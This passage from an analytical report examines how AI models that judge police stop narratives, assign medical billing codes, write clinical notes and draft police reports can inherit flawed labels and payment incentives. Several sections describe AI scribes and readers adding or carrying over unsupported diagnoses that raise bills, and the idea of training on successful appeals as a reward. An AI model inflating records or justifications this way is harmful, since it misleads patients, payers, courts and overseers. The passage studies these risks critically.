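Some of the rewriting would make reports more complete, as when an officer adds the robbery victim's description that he had forgotten to mention. But the final text would not show whether the officer had remembered a fact or invented one. Sergeants in Philadelphia already have to send incomplete forms back for revision, but a model would respond in seconds and officers could query it as often as they liked. The model's 90 percent accuracy would no longer be a reliable guide, because Abrams and Choi measured it on reports that officers had written without its help.

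Requiring officers to state their grounds before a stop would help somewhat, because they would not yet know what a search will find and so could not use the result to improve their account. Abrams and Choi also suggest basing the advice on body-camera recordings, which are harder to manipulate than a written description.

### Checking the verdicts against events

The study's data include whether officers found contraband, such as drugs, weapons or stolen property. They found it in 7.7 percent of the stops that the attorneys judged. A researcher could compare how often officers found contraband in stops that the model passed and in stops that it rejected, but Abrams and Choi do not report this comparison.

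The researchers' earlier workshop paper, *Are Police Biased?*, used the narratives to help model the outcomes of stops, but they left contraband prediction out of the later work because officers write their reports after the search. If officers mention bulges mainly when they have found a gun, the word "bulge" would predict guns in the reports but not on the street. The researchers argue that this does not affect their task, since attorneys judge the text however it came to be written. That is true if the aim is to imitate the attorneys, but not if it is to find illegal stops, because an officer's hindsight could make a poorly justified stop look lawful.

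The plaintiffs' 2020 report allows a rough test of the attorneys' labels, though not of the model. In a sample from late 2019, officers found contraband in 33 of the 303 frisks that the attorneys judged lawful (10.9 percent) and in 14 of the 153 that they judged to lack reasonable suspicion (9.2 percent). Frisks with a sufficient written justification were only slightly more likely to turn up contraband, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

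Contraband is an imperfect check, because a lawful frisk often finds nothing and the legal question is whether the person seemed armed and dangerous. But guns were even rarer, with 7 found in the sample's 485 frisks. Officers who gave a "bulge" as a reason found a gun in 1 of 78 frisks in 2014 and 2 of 88 in the last quarter of 2019. A reported bulge was therefore a poor guide to whether someone had a gun, but these figures do not show that officers invented the bulges, many of which may have been phones or wallets.

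Before running this test on the model, a researcher would have to remove any mention of what the search found. Llama 3's prompt listed possession of contraband as a ground for suspicion, although the attorneys were not supposed to let a later discovery justify a stop.

Even then, contraband could be used to test the verdicts only on average. Someone would have to watch the video to learn whether the man outside the store took money. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used AI to analyze New York body-camera footage and found evidence of underreported stops, according to a University of Michigan announcement. A model that reads only officers' reports cannot judge stops that officers didn't report.

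## Models trained on clinical notes and billing codes

Abrams and Choi trained their model on attorneys' judgments of what police officers had written. Developers of medical coding software often have no such judgments. Instead, they give a model a clinical note and treat the billing codes the hospital or clinic assigned as the correct answer. The model scores well if it lists the same codes, whether or not the patient had the illnesses they represent.

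### Billed codes as the correct answer

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective. For each note *n* with reference codes *C*, the penalty is −log P(*C* | *n*), where P(*C* | *n*) is the probability the model assigns to those codes given the note. This is the same kind of penalty used for a note-writing model, applied to codes instead of words. The formula contains only the note and the codes, so a fact about the patient that appears in neither cannot affect the training.

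Developers then test the model on notes it has not seen. *Precision* is the share of the model's codes that are among the reference codes, and *recall* is the share of the reference codes that the model found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it reaches 1 only when the model's codes match the reference codes exactly.

In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. The researchers concentrated on the first four recorded codes for each stay, since these usually cover the most important diagnoses. That makes medical sense, but the test omits many of the codes that hospitals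 have a financial reason to add, because a complication further down the list can still raise the payment.

A model can predict billing codes perfectly and still be wrong about which patients were treated for a condition. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 hospital stays have a billed code for hyponatremia, or low blood sodium. Doctors treated the condition in 150 of them. In the other 50, a doctor wrote "hyponatremia" for a passing low reading that nobody acted on. Doctors also treated low sodium in 30 other stays, but nobody coded it.

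| Model (invented example) | Unsupported codes | Missed illnesses | F1 against the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the bills exactly | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Omits the unsupported codes | 0 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Is right about every patient | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

A developer who chose among these models by F1 would pick the one that makes the most mistakes about patients.

A real model would not copy every billing mistake. If a coder mistyped a digit, nothing in the note would predict the error, so the model would probably give the right code and score slightly lower for it. The 50 unsupported codes are different because the doctor wrote "hyponatremia" in each of those notes, and federal rules require coders to accept a diagnosis the doctor has written. The model follows the rules when it assigns these codes, but it repeats the mistake in the note, and a more accurate coding model would do so more reliably.

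Billing data can also contain codes with no basis in the note. Yuan and colleagues avoided the MIMIC databases partly for this reason. They say the notes come from intensive care while the codes cover the patient's whole stay, so a reader often cannot verify a code from the note. Their objection is weaker for discharge summaries, which describe the whole stay. Where the codes cover more than the note does, training rewards a model for guessing at illnesses the note never mentions.

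Billed codes can mislead researchers even when they use them only to score a model. *Evaluating a large language model for identifying key comorbidities* (*International Journal of Obesity*, July 2026) tested a model on 350 MIMIC-IV summaries of patients with obesity. The model had to identify type 2 diabetes, hypertension, hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) and obstructive sleep apnea. Its F1 scores against the billed codes ranged from 0.815 to 0.948, according to HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026), an article on a website for medical coders. The researchers also reviewed every summary by hand. The model's answers matched that review 96 to 97 percent of the time for three of the conditions but only 86 percent for hyperlipidemia, which is about 48 disagreements.

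HCC Buddy objects that a tool which reliably reproduces the codes on a claim will also reproduce the weak ones. The manual review partly answers this, because it compared the model with the text rather than the bill. But it checked only whether the summary documented the condition, not whether the doctor dealt with the condition during that stay or whether the patient had it.

### Codes that experts checked

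Developers can ask an expert to code the notes again. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for ProFees, an Oracle system that chooses the billing level for office visits. The team collected 216 real visits. For each one, a professional coder had already set the final billing code by confirming or correcting the physician's choice. Oracle's expert recoded 117 of the visits and disagreed with the final code in 65 (56 percent).

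A model that matched those bills perfectly would have scored 44 percent against the expert's codes. The disagreements do not show how many bills were too high, because a billed level can also be too low. Only one expert did the recoding, so some of the errors could be the expert's own. But Nassar and colleagues also cite a federal estimate that 42 percent of Medicare claims for this type of service had the wrong code in 2010.

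ProFees uses prompts and retrieved examples, which include an expert's reasoning about similar visits, instead of fine-tuning. On 99 test visits coded by the same expert, it was about 34 percentage points more accurate than a single simple prompt and about 37 points more accurate than a commercial coding tool. Some of that gain could come from learning the expert's personal preferences from the examples.

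The expert worked from the note and other data in the record, which limits what this kind of check can catch. The level of an office visit depends on the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment, and two of the three must reach a level for the doctor to bill it. Suppose a doctor sees a man about his high blood pressure, orders no tests and renews his prescription. Managing a prescription drug normally counts as moderate risk. If the doctor writes that his blood pressure is "stable," the problem is low complexity and so is the visit. If the doctor writes "worsening," both become moderate. An expert who reads "worsening" will approve the higher level, unless they also check the man's earlier readings and find no change.

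Yuan and colleagues had two expert annotators code each of 207 outpatient notes and an arbitrator settle their disagreements. They then tested general models from 2024 against these codes. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.56 with its best prompt. Current models would probably do better. The 2024 models coded symptoms that a listed diagnosis already explained, and they coded suspected illnesses, although outpatient coders should code only confirmed ones. In one case a model mistook a hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and added a code for diabetes.

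Most of these models had no fine-tuning on billing data. So if a model trained on hospital bills lists too many codes, a developer cannot assume it learned this from upcoding. The developer would need to compare it with the same model before that training.

Yuan and colleagues prefer extra codes to missing ones, because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. That is reasonable if coders do delete them, but a hospital has less financial reason to look for extra codes than for missing ones.

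### A model trained on synthetic notes

Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3-70B on notes about fictional patients because models can memorize private details from real notes. The researchers work at Veradigm, a health technology company, and Snowflake, a data company.

To make the notes on diagnoses, the researchers began with real clinical documents and derived descriptions of their structure and writing style, leaving out patients' details. Software picked a diagnosis code at random and added others that could plausibly occur with it. A language model then wrote a note to fit the codes and the style. To produce the reference answers, software searched in a separate step for codes that resembled each part of the finished note, and a language model chose among them, citing its evidence. The researchers made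 notes on medical procedures in a similar way. They trained on 95 percent of the data and kept 5 percent for evaluation.

With fine-tuning, the model's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.70 for exact diagnosis codes and from 0.19 to 0.74 for procedure codes. These are large gains, but the scores measure agreement with codes that another model chose.

Clinical experts then reviewed 100 of the synthetic notes, accepting or rejecting each machine-made diagnosis code. Measured against the codes they accepted, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of only 0.44, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.32. For every 10 codes the experts accepted, the model listed about 27, of which about 9 matched, so a coder using it would have to delete about two of every three suggestions.

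The true precision could be somewhat higher, because the experts judged only codes that the labeling step had proposed. If that step missed a correct code and the fine-tuned model found it, the code counted as an error. Still, the model's precision against the machine-made labels was 0.85 in the same three areas (advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances). Cook and colleagues calculated the two averages differently, but such a large drop suggests that the model had learned to produce many codes of the kind the experts rejected. The labeling model's codes did not affect any bill, so this is not evidence of learned upcoding. It does show that a model can agree closely with its labels and still list far too many codes by an expert's standard.

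Synthetic notes avoid some of the incentives behind real bills, but they lack the evidence needed to study unsupported diagnoses. An invented patient has no blood tests or treatment records outside the note that could contradict it. The style descriptions could still carry over some of the original doctors' habits, which this study did not test.

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average score on nine tests of medical knowledge from 83 to 80 percent. The loss is small, but a model would need that knowledge to detect a diagnosis that does not fit the rest of a note.

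### When models read notes by other models

Coding models and other software will increasingly read AI-written notes as clinics adopt note-writing tools. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with doubtful diagnoses is described earlier, also tested the effect of adding ordinary AI summaries to a record. They used the same 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database that predates AI documentation. Seven "reader" models each wrote an account of the patient's stay, which the researchers compared with a clinician's account.

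In some versions of each record, another model inserted summaries of the earlier notes. This imitates *note bloat*, the buildup of redundant text in medical records. Other versions had the same amount of copied human text or standard filler in the same places, so length alone could not explain a difference between these versions and the ones with summaries.

When the inserted notes made up a quarter of the record, overlap with the clinician's wording was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower with AI summaries than with copied human notes, across all seven readers. The drop was small, about half the variation between one model's repeated attempts at the same summary. Having a model reword the copied notes without changing their content made no clear difference to the overlap, so the content of the AI summaries, not their style, probably caused the drop.

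The main reader also made about four more claims per summary. The share of its claims that the clinician's account supported fell by 3.7 points, but the share that contradicted the account hardly changed, so some of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician had left out as unimportant. If a coding tool billed for such details, a comparison with the clinician's account would not show whether it was coding more completely or upcoding.

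The experiment with doubtful diagnoses tested for *diagnostic overcall*, Liu and colleagues' term for AI adding an unconfirmed diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. They counted an inserted diagnosis as carried over only if it was missing from the summary of the same record without the insertion, which excludes illnesses the reader model would have suggested anyway. The main reader model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, carried over 24.6 percent of related diagnoses and 16.1 percent of unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

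Liu and colleagues scored five other readers on this test, leaving out the seventh, Qwen, because it had written the insertions and was judging the results. The five readers' rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 percent for related diagnoses and from 2.5 to 23.9 percent for unrelated ones. The two models whose summaries rated highest for accuracy carried over the most inserted diagnoses, so choosing a reader for its general quality might not help. The way the insertions were written may also matter, since the main reader's rates fell to 10.2 and 8.3 percent when another model, Nemotron, wrote shorter ones.

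Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of summary quality with and without the inserted diagnosis. Only two showed a detectable change, about as many as chance would produce, and both changes were small. These scores rate the summary as a whole, so one additional "possible" illness hardly affects them.

The readers were also prompted to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it, which they almost always did. They had no indication that the inserted sentence was less reliable than the rest of the record. The study did not test human readers, so it is unclear whether a doctor relying on the same notes would have left the diagnosis out more often.

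Keeping the word "possible" is less of a safeguard in a hospital than in an outpatient clinic. Federal coding rules generally let hospitals code a diagnosis that is still "possible" or "probable" at discharge as if the patient had it. The readers were writing part of the discharge summary, so a coder might sometimes be able to bill for a doubtful diagnosis if a doctor signed the summary without removing it.

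The carry-over rates are harder to interpret because the reviewing clinician, one of the researchers, judged only 14 of 24 insertions to be true overcalls and considered most of the other 10 reasonable given the record. Liu and colleagues had chosen diagnoses that appeared in neither the billed codes nor the chart text, but their search could miss an illness recorded under another name. A missing code therefore did not reliably show that the diagnosis was unsupported.

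Seven of the 14 true overcalls reached the summaries. This is not an estimate of how often overcalls carry over, because the researchers picked half of the 24 cases from those the automatic evaluator had flagged as carrying the diagnosis over.

### What a test of upcoding would need

Liu and colleagues changed the text in the prompt, not the readers' training data, and neither the writer nor the readers had a payment goal. They also instructed a model to insert each doubtful diagnosis, so the results do not show how often AI tools add such diagnoses without being told to.

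In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three small models to reword hospital notes, then trained separate coding models on the original and reworded versions. They tested each coding model on the kind of notes it was trained on. Those trained on reworded notes scored 4 to 10 percent lower on diagnosis codes because the rewording had dropped details. In long notes, one of the three rewording models kept only about 31 percent of the facts. The billed codes stayed the same while some of the evidence for them was lost, so a coding model could learn to assign codes with less support in the text. The researchers did not test for this, and payment was not a motive for the rewording.

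Researchers could test whether payment affects which diagnoses AI tools write by having a model summarize the same records twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to support the highest justifiable bill. They would then count the diagnoses in each set of summaries that the records don't support.

Carry-over needs a separate test, using pairs of diagnoses that are equally plausible for the patient but affect payment differently. For a patient who has survived a heart attack, one version of the record could mention possible low sodium, which can move the stay into a better-paid group, and another possible low potassium, which Medicare does not count as a complication. If readers carried over the low sodium more often across many such pairs, they would be favoring diagnoses that raise payment. If they carried over both equally, hospitals could still receive extra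 money, but the readers would not be the source of the bias.

The summaries would also have to go through a coding model, because a diagnosis affects the bill only if it becomes a code. Clinicians would have to check each diagnosis against laboratory results and treatment, because the study is meant to test the billed codes.

Researchers could test the training route with the two-copy comparison described earlier, fine-tuning one copy of a model on records with the better-paying diagnoses inserted and the other on the same records without them.

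## AI scribes and the rise in billed complexity

Clinics already use AI to write notes and suggest billing codes, so researchers can look for its effects in the bills. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Over roughly the same period, bills described increasingly complicated patients and visits. Several analyses published in 2026 linked the two trends, but most could not identify which software a hospital used, and none examined what the software had learned in training.

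### From a recorded visit to a bill

An AI scribe captures the conversation through a microphone in the exam room. Software separates the speakers' voices and transcribes them, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of one such system in England. The doctor should then correct the draft and sign it. In the United States, a coder or another program uses the signed note to choose the billing codes.

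Suppose a man comes in to renew his blood pressure prescription and mentions on his way out that his arthritic knee is no worse. His blood pressure is stable. Renewing the prescription already counts as moderate risk, and two stable chronic illnesses count as a moderate problem, so adding the knee to the note would raise the visit from level 3 to level 4 on a five-level scale. The billing rules allow the higher level only if the doctor dealt with the knee during the visit.

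The clinic's template might require a status and plan for every chronic illness, which encourages the model to fill in both even if the doctor only said "good." The prompt might include an instruction to write a note that supports the bill. Either could produce "osteoarthritis of the knee, stable, continue current treatment." Another program might search the man's old records and suggest more diagnoses, and a coding tool might then propose level 4 to a busy coder. The sentence about the knee records the visit more fully if the doctor examined the knee and told the man to keep taking his painkiller, but it is unsupported if the doctor just nodded. An auditor would need the recording to tell which happened, because the note would be the same.

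Dashevsky (2026), in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity*, gives a physician's view. A doctor may manage a patient's chronic cough, slightly low sodium and recently changed water pill but record a code for only one. Dashevsky thinks scribes are correcting such omissions. He also warns that most doctors never see the final codes, so signing the note does not mean they have approved the bill.

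Companies sell these products as a way to raise revenue. Ambience, a scribe vendor, advertises about $13,000 in added revenue per clinician per year. *Policy brief*, an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a shift in vendors' marketing from saving doctors time to bringing in money. Customers want this too. A news article circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) describes a health-system buyer telling a vendor that she needs "coding uplift," meaning higher payment per visit. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, which analyzes clinicians' discussions of scribes, found that many valued them for capturing wording that payment rules require. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to design scribes around billing, although the advertising does not show how any particular scribe works.

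### Physicians who adopted scribes at UCSF

The best-controlled of the 2026 studies comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which offered scribes to 2,018 physicians starting in August 2023. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 million outpatient visits with 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. The study measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price.

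The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among physicians without a scribe over the same weeks. This removes constant differences between physicians and any rise that affected everyone. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 prices, and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often.

According to UCSF's summary of the study, RVUs rose 5.8 percent and visits rose 2.8 percent, which works out to roughly 3 percent more billing per visit. About half of the extra revenue therefore came from seeing more patients, which doesn't depend on how notes are worded. The other half could reflect extra services, more complete documentation of the care provided, or upcoding. Longer visits are an unlikely explanation because the researchers accounted for visit length. They also adjusted for patients'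 earlier illnesses.

Adopters' billing had not been rising faster than their colleagues' before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But physicians chose when to start, and some may have started when they were planning a busier schedule. Holmgren and colleagues call for randomized studies and for research into whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

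Other health systems may have gained more. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) came out of a January workshop with health systems, insurers, software companies and federal agencies. After one system introduced scribes, its level 5 visits rose 5 percent, according to HIT Consultant's summary of the report. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, puts the extra revenue at $1,004 per provider a month, or about $12,000 a year. That is four times the UCSF figure, but it comes from one system and could include the effects of other changes there.

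### Six health systems from 2018 to 2024

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent.

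These increases are large, but Trilliant did not compare the six systems with others that had no scribes. It also started counting in 2018, years before scribes became common. Trilliant's earlier analysis of physician offices in general found that the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. The measures differ slightly, since the one for the six systems combines levels 4 and 5, but much of the rise at those systems would probably have happened without AI.

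Another likely cause is a 2021 change in the billing rules for office visits, which gave less weight to how much history and examination the doctor records. Billing levels continued to rise between 2021 and 2024 for established patients in every broad category of diagnosis, which could be due to scribes or to doctors gradually adjusting to the new rules.

Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to bill too little and scribes follow the rules more reliably. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, acknowledges in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there is no hard evidence either way. She also says Trilliant's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems.

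Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate fraud, but unsupported coding can spread without a conspiracy. Unrelated hospitals have long responded to the same payment rules in similar ways, and many clinics could buy the same product without knowing how it words a diagnosis.

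### Hospital stays covered by Blue Cross plans

The most widely cited 2026 analysis of hospital bills is *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). It comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers cover about one in three Americans. The analysis covers hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. A stay counted as complex if its payment group included a complication or second illness.

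In the tenth of hospitals where complexity grew fastest, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. At the others, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Wennberg and colleagues think the gap in growth suggests that something specific happened at the fast-growing hospitals. But they sorted the hospitals by growth, so the top tenth would have grown faster than the rest even if chance caused some of the differences. The starting and finishing levels are more informative, because the fast-growing hospitals began below the others, so some of the rise could be catching up, but ended well above them.

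Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute 1.8 percentage points of that rise to coding. To estimate the effect of coding over the whole study period, they calculated what hospital stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. This method counts any real worsening in patients' health as a change in coding. They say care did not increase to match the billed complexity, but they report treatment figures only for maternity patients.

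The researchers also inferred the use of AI, because insurance claims do not record which software a hospital used. They note that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools, and they list hospitals named in press releases, but they do not compare hospitals that had the tools with those that did not. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* comes closer, reporting that a complexity rating at one hospital rose by 6.7 percent after the hospital announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the same state. One hospital is not enough to establish a pattern, especially if the association picked it because its rise was large.

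In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Holmgren treats the effect of scribes on revenue from hospital stays as still unknown. If AI did raise the billed complexity of these stays, much of the increase may have come from programs that search charts for billable diagnoses, so scribes may be the wrong tool to examine.

### The rise in postpartum anemia

Heavy bleeding after childbirth can leave a woman with too few red blood cells, a condition that hospitals code as *acute posthemorrhagic anemia*. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the share of maternity patients given this code grew by more than 30 percent to hospitals where it grew less or fell.

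| Per 1,000 maternity admissions | Anemia coded, spring 2022 | Anemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with fast growth in the code | 40 | 123 | 8 | 12 |
| Other hospitals | 79 | 82 | 11 | 11 |

At the fast-growing hospitals, 83 more women per 1,000 had the diagnosis, but only 4 more had a transfusion. The transfusion rate rose by half, but from such a low level that it accounts for very little of the increase in the diagnosis, and Wennberg and colleagues describe it as relatively flat. Even if every woman who had a transfusion in 2025 also had the code, 111 of the 123 women per 1,000 with the code had no transfusion.

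These figures are good evidence that women did not start bleeding three times as heavily, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that hospitals were recording anemia more completely. If a hospital had always treated these women but left the diagnosis off their bills, adding it would not change the number of transfusions. Doctors also usually reserve transfusions for severe anemia and treat milder cases with iron, which the researchers did not count. Most of the added diagnoses were therefore either mild cases or not anemia at all.

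Comparing the fast-growing hospitals with the others gives a rough check on the catching-up explanation. The fast-growing hospitals began with about half the others' rate, and reaching the others' 2025 rate of 82 per 1,000 would account for 42 of their 83 additional diagnoses. Catching up could explain the remaining 41 only if the other hospitals were still missing many cases.

One insurer also reviewed patients' charts at a hospital system it chose from among the largest outliers in the country. The share of maternity admissions with the code there had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Reviewers, helped by the insurer's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases they audited met established clinical criteria.

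If that rate held for all the coded cases in 2024, at most 47 of every 235 women with the diagnosis had anemia that met the criteria, and at least 188 did not. The 47 is still more than the 29 per 1,000 whom the hospital coded in 2022, so the hospital could have found some real cases it used to miss while adding many more unsupported ones.

This is the strongest evidence in the 2026 studies of unsupported diagnoses, because the reviewers compared the claims with the charts. But Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts they read, how they chose them or which criteria they used. The insurer also stood to save money by finding the diagnoses invalid. The hospital system was an extreme case, so its error rate should not be applied to the rest of the country.

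### Three explanations for the added diagnoses

If AI tools did add diagnoses to bills, they may have recorded real conditions that clinicians would have left out. Or a vendor or clinic may have set the tools up to favor better-paying terms. The language model may also have learned during training to use such terms too freely, even without a billing instruction. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

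| Explanation | Treatment | Denials | Chart audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller capture | Doctors were already caring for most of the added conditions | Few, and most appeals succeed | Most added diagnoses meet clinical criteria |
| Products tuned to billing | Little care for many added conditions, mostly ones that raise payment | Few until insurers check the facts behind the note | Many added diagnoses fail, but fewer after the clinic removes the billing instructions |
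| Wording learned in training | Little care for many added conditions, including some that do not affect this clinic's payment | Few at first, because the notes resemble ones that insurers have paid | Many added diagnoses fail, even with a neutral template and prompt |

The anemia audit is evidence against fuller capture being the main explanation at that one hospital system. The UCSF result on denials is consistent with all three explanations, because an insurer can approve a claim that matches the note without knowing whether the note is true. Trilliant's data cover billing levels but not whether patients received care that matched those levels.

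None of the studies can separate the effects of a scribe's billing settings from the effects of its training. That would require running the same recordings through a scribe with and without its billing instructions, as in the prompt tests described earlier. If unsupported diagnoses still appeared without the instructions, that would suggest training as the cause, although the tool could also have mistranscribed the conversation or copied an error from an old note.

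The unevenness of the rise slightly favors local causes. A tendency built into a widely used model should appear at most hospitals that use it, but use of the anemia code surged at some hospitals and barely changed at others. However, nobody knows which of those hospitals shared a product. AI might not have been the cause at all, since a hospital's documentation staff could run a campaign to get doctors to write "acute posthemorrhagic anemia." Hospital coding was already becoming more intense before generative AI.

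Trilliant says that scribes create a time-stamped record of each visit, which insurers could use to check a claim, but GAO cautions that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. GAO also reports that few independent studies have tested the accuracy of scribes and coding tools, and that the overall effect of these tools on health spending is uncertain. One coding company claims more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital system, but that figure may only measure whether the codes match the notes.

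### The hospitals' reply and the insurers' case

Hospitals earn more when their bills show sicker patients. The American Hospital Association, which represents them, says in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that claims that AI is driving the rise in coded severity are unsubstantiated. It attributes the rise to an aging population, more chronic disease, new coding guidelines and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. It adds that people still check the codes that AI tools suggest.

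These are plausible reasons for some of the national increase, but they do not explain the anemia figures well, because women giving birth did not age noticeably in three years and few births moved to outpatient clinics. The association also cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the *case-mix index*, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals calculate that index from the payment groups on their bills, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or coding became more intense.

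The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents insurers, which save money when they can reject or reduce a claim. In September 2026, it estimated that more intense coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association again pointed to anemia, this time after major bowel surgery, and noted that transfusions had not risen to match. That comparison has the same weakness as the maternity figures, since transfusions would not rise if hospitals were only recording cases they had previously missed.

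In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, accepts that some of the increase may be correct coding but thinks upcoding made easier by technology is more likely. She asks why a hospital's coding would diverge from that of a similar hospital with similar patients. One possible answer is that the similar hospital records too little. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University whom Bot Mutiny also quotes, says many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, while others raise payment without affecting the patient's care.

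The association's larger estimate deserves more caution. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the national cost at about $2.3 billion, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. But the issue brief by Wennberg and colleagues covers only hospital stays and gives neither figure.

### Automatic payment cuts

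Some insurers have started *downcoding*, or paying for a visit at a lower level than the one billed, before researchers have settled why billed complexity rose. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, which cites the article in *npj Digital Medicine*. The Advisory Board (2026) reports that many insurers now look for unusual patterns of high-level bills and pay for one level lower, an average difference of about $50 a visit. At that rate, about 61 reduced visits a year would cancel the average gain per physician at UCSF.

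The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often make these cuts without reading the medical records and then reverse them on appeal. Its point about accuracy is strong, because a rule based only on billing patterns will reduce payment for a doctor whose patients really are sicker and cannot identify which diagnoses are false. The association also points out that some of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when this raises their own payments, which is a fair criticism of the insurers but does not show that the hospitals' bills are right.

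If insurers restore downcoded payments when a note contains enough justification, vendors also have a new incentive to make their scribes write more of it, whether or not the doctor did more for the patient. A developer could use successful appeals as a training reward.

Insurers could instead lower their rates for every visit. But clinics without AI scribes would then lose income because of other clinics' bills, and would have another reason to buy one.

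## Police reports drafted by AI from body-camera audio

Police departments use software that, much like an AI scribe, turns body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer corrects and signs. No payment depends on the wording, but the report may have to show that a stop or search was lawful. The best-documented product is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly employed by Axon, describes how Draft One works and reports pilots at 326 police agencies.

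### From the recording to the signature

When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Axon's Draft One then gives a general language model the transcript and a detailed prompt about quality and safety, but not the video. *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), an Axon marketing paper, names OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model, though the system can switch to others.

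When the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model writes a bracketed blank starting with "INSERT." Axon's sample report on a speeding driver has one blank for how the officer measured the speed and another for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation." The officer has to edit or remove every blank, then sign the report.

Suppose an officer sees a man outside a store with one hand in his jacket and says, "Hold up, what's in your pocket?" The man answers, "My phone." The transcript contains both remarks but nothing about the hand or why the officer stopped him. A good draft would report the exchange and leave a blank for the officer to explain the reason for the stop, because the legality of the stop depends on that reason.

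The officer also enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge. Kulkarni and colleagues say that these details play no role in generating the draft, which should reflect only the transcript. Excluding the charge matters for threshold terms because it indicates what the report will have to justify. Reports of gun arrests often mention a bulge or a hand near the waistband, and a model that knew the charge might describe the man with the phone in those terms.

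Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says that when officers work in Axon's own records system, the draft includes whatever they have already entered in the report's other fields. It recommends filling in all of those fields first but does not say whether they include the offense. If they do, the charge could reach the model.

According to the guide, officers can also type or dictate notes for the model to work into the narrative, and a department can let them generate a draft with no recording at all. A phrase such as "furtive movement" in an AI draft can therefore come from the officer's notes rather than the recording.

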